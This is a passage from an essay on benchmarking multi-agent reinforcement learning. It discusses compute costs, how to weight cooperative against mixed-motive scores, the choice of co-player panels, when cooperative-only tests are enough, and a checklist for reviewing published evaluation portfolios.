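Separate scores can also be used to test whether the methods' order changes between the two halves. In the invented example, A leads by 0.18 in the cooperative half and trails by 0.18 in the mixed-motive half. If the errors are independent and each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.03, each gap has a standard error of about 0.04, and the reversal is convincing. If each average instead has a standard error of 0.10, each gap has a standard error of about 0.14, and neither half has a clear winner.

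### Cost, weights and co-players

The most practical objection to a portfolio is the amount of compute it needs. Ten runs on each of SMAC's 14 maps means 140 runs per method, before any tuning. Adding five mixed-motive environments brings the total to 190, and repeating those five under three rewards brings it to 290. Few university groups could do this for a long list of methods.

The mixed-motive half may, however, cost less than the cooperative half. At the average cost in Pant and Yu's study, ten runs of one method in all 20 of their environments would cost about $300. Gorsane and colleagues describe SMAC as one of the most expensive MARL environments. Using SocialJax instead of Melting Pot can also save time.

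A group with a fixed budget can run Clean Up in place of some SMAC maps. The best maps to replace are those where the top methods already win almost every battle, because another run there is unlikely to show which of two good methods is better. The researcher should choose which maps to leave out before the experiment and leave out the same ones for every method.

Combining the two halves into a single score also requires a weight, which critics can reasonably call arbitrary. Reporting separate scores avoids this problem. Tešić and colleagues mention a rating approach that is unaffected by redundant tasks, which would stop a suite from gaining influence by including several near-copies of one game. It could not settle how much coordination matters compared with resistance to exploitation, which depends on where the agents will work.

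Someone who has to choose one method needs a weight and should base it on the intended use. Suppose an operator expects 80% of its robots' encounters to be with its own robots and 20% with those of other companies. If mistakes are equally serious in both kinds of encounter, the invented scores give A 0.82 and B 0.71. If an encounter with another company's robots matters ten times as much, the weight on the cooperative half falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 2), or about 0.29, and B scores higher. The operator can explain and revise these assumptions, but couldn't do the same for a weight based on the number of maps in SMAC.

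The dependence on co-players is harder to address because no choice of co-players is neutral. A fixed panel of cooperators, defectors and reciprocators makes a test repeatable, but it may not represent the agents a system will meet. Researchers reporting mixed-motive results should therefore name the panel and give a score for each type of co-player. They can then claim that a method resists exploitation by the defectors in that panel, but not that it resists exploitation in general.

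This conclusion is weaker than most researchers would like, but it is more informative than one that leaves out the other players. Cooperative scores have a similar limit, since a team's win rate depends on the scripted enemy and on partners from the same training run.

### When cooperative tests are enough

As Samvelyan and colleagues point out, many important systems have a single user who sets one overall goal. For such a system, mixed-motive tests may be irrelevant and could even lead to a worse choice of method. A company whose warehouse robots all share one reward and never meet anyone else's robots should prefer method A, but an average that includes B's skill in social dilemmas could favor B.

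In traffic, the right kind of evaluation depends on which agents the system controls. A city that runs all its traffic lights can train them to reduce the average journey time, and the lights have no interests of their own. Drivers who choose their own routes have conflicting interests, because the fastest route for one driver may slow down everyone else. A cooperative evaluation would suit the traffic lights but not a navigation system that serves individual drivers.

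A cooperative-only evaluation is enough when all of the following are true:

- One owner sets the goal for every agent that learns or adapts.
- The reward used in training reflects that shared goal and does not set the agents against one another.
- Any other players behave in a fixed way, or the evaluation includes realistic versions of them.
- The researcher claims only that the method works for teams of this kind.

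The warehouse company would break the second condition if it rewarded each robot for its own deliveries to speed up learning.

Evaluation is not simple even when all the agents have one owner. The nine-agent programming teams described earlier worked for one client and still neglected dangerous faults. A set of social dilemmas would probably not have revealed this neglect. The company would do better to spend its budget on a wider range of cooperative tests, including rare rewards, partners from other training runs, and situations where one robot has information that another needs.

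Research on a narrow technical problem can also use only cooperative benchmarks. A paper about credit assignment in teams does not need to include the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as its title and conclusions refer to cooperative learning. A paper needs mixed-motive benchmarks as well when it makes a broader claim, or when agents with different owners will use the method.

### Judging someone else's portfolio

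A reader can check most of a published portfolio with these questions:

1. What does the paper claim, and does each part of the claim have an environment that could prove it wrong?
2. Do the learning agents in the mixed-motive half really have conflicting rewards, or did the researchers add their rewards together?
3. Did the researchers choose the environments, versions and co-players before seeing the results?
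4. Did the same method run in both halves, with the same tuning budget for every competitor? If it had to change, does the paper explain how?
5. Are there at least several training runs for each result, with intervals and a count of failed or missing runs?
6. Does the paper report the two halves separately, and would its ranking survive a different number of tasks in each?
7. Do the mixed-motive results show what happened to each agent and to the co-players, as well as the average?
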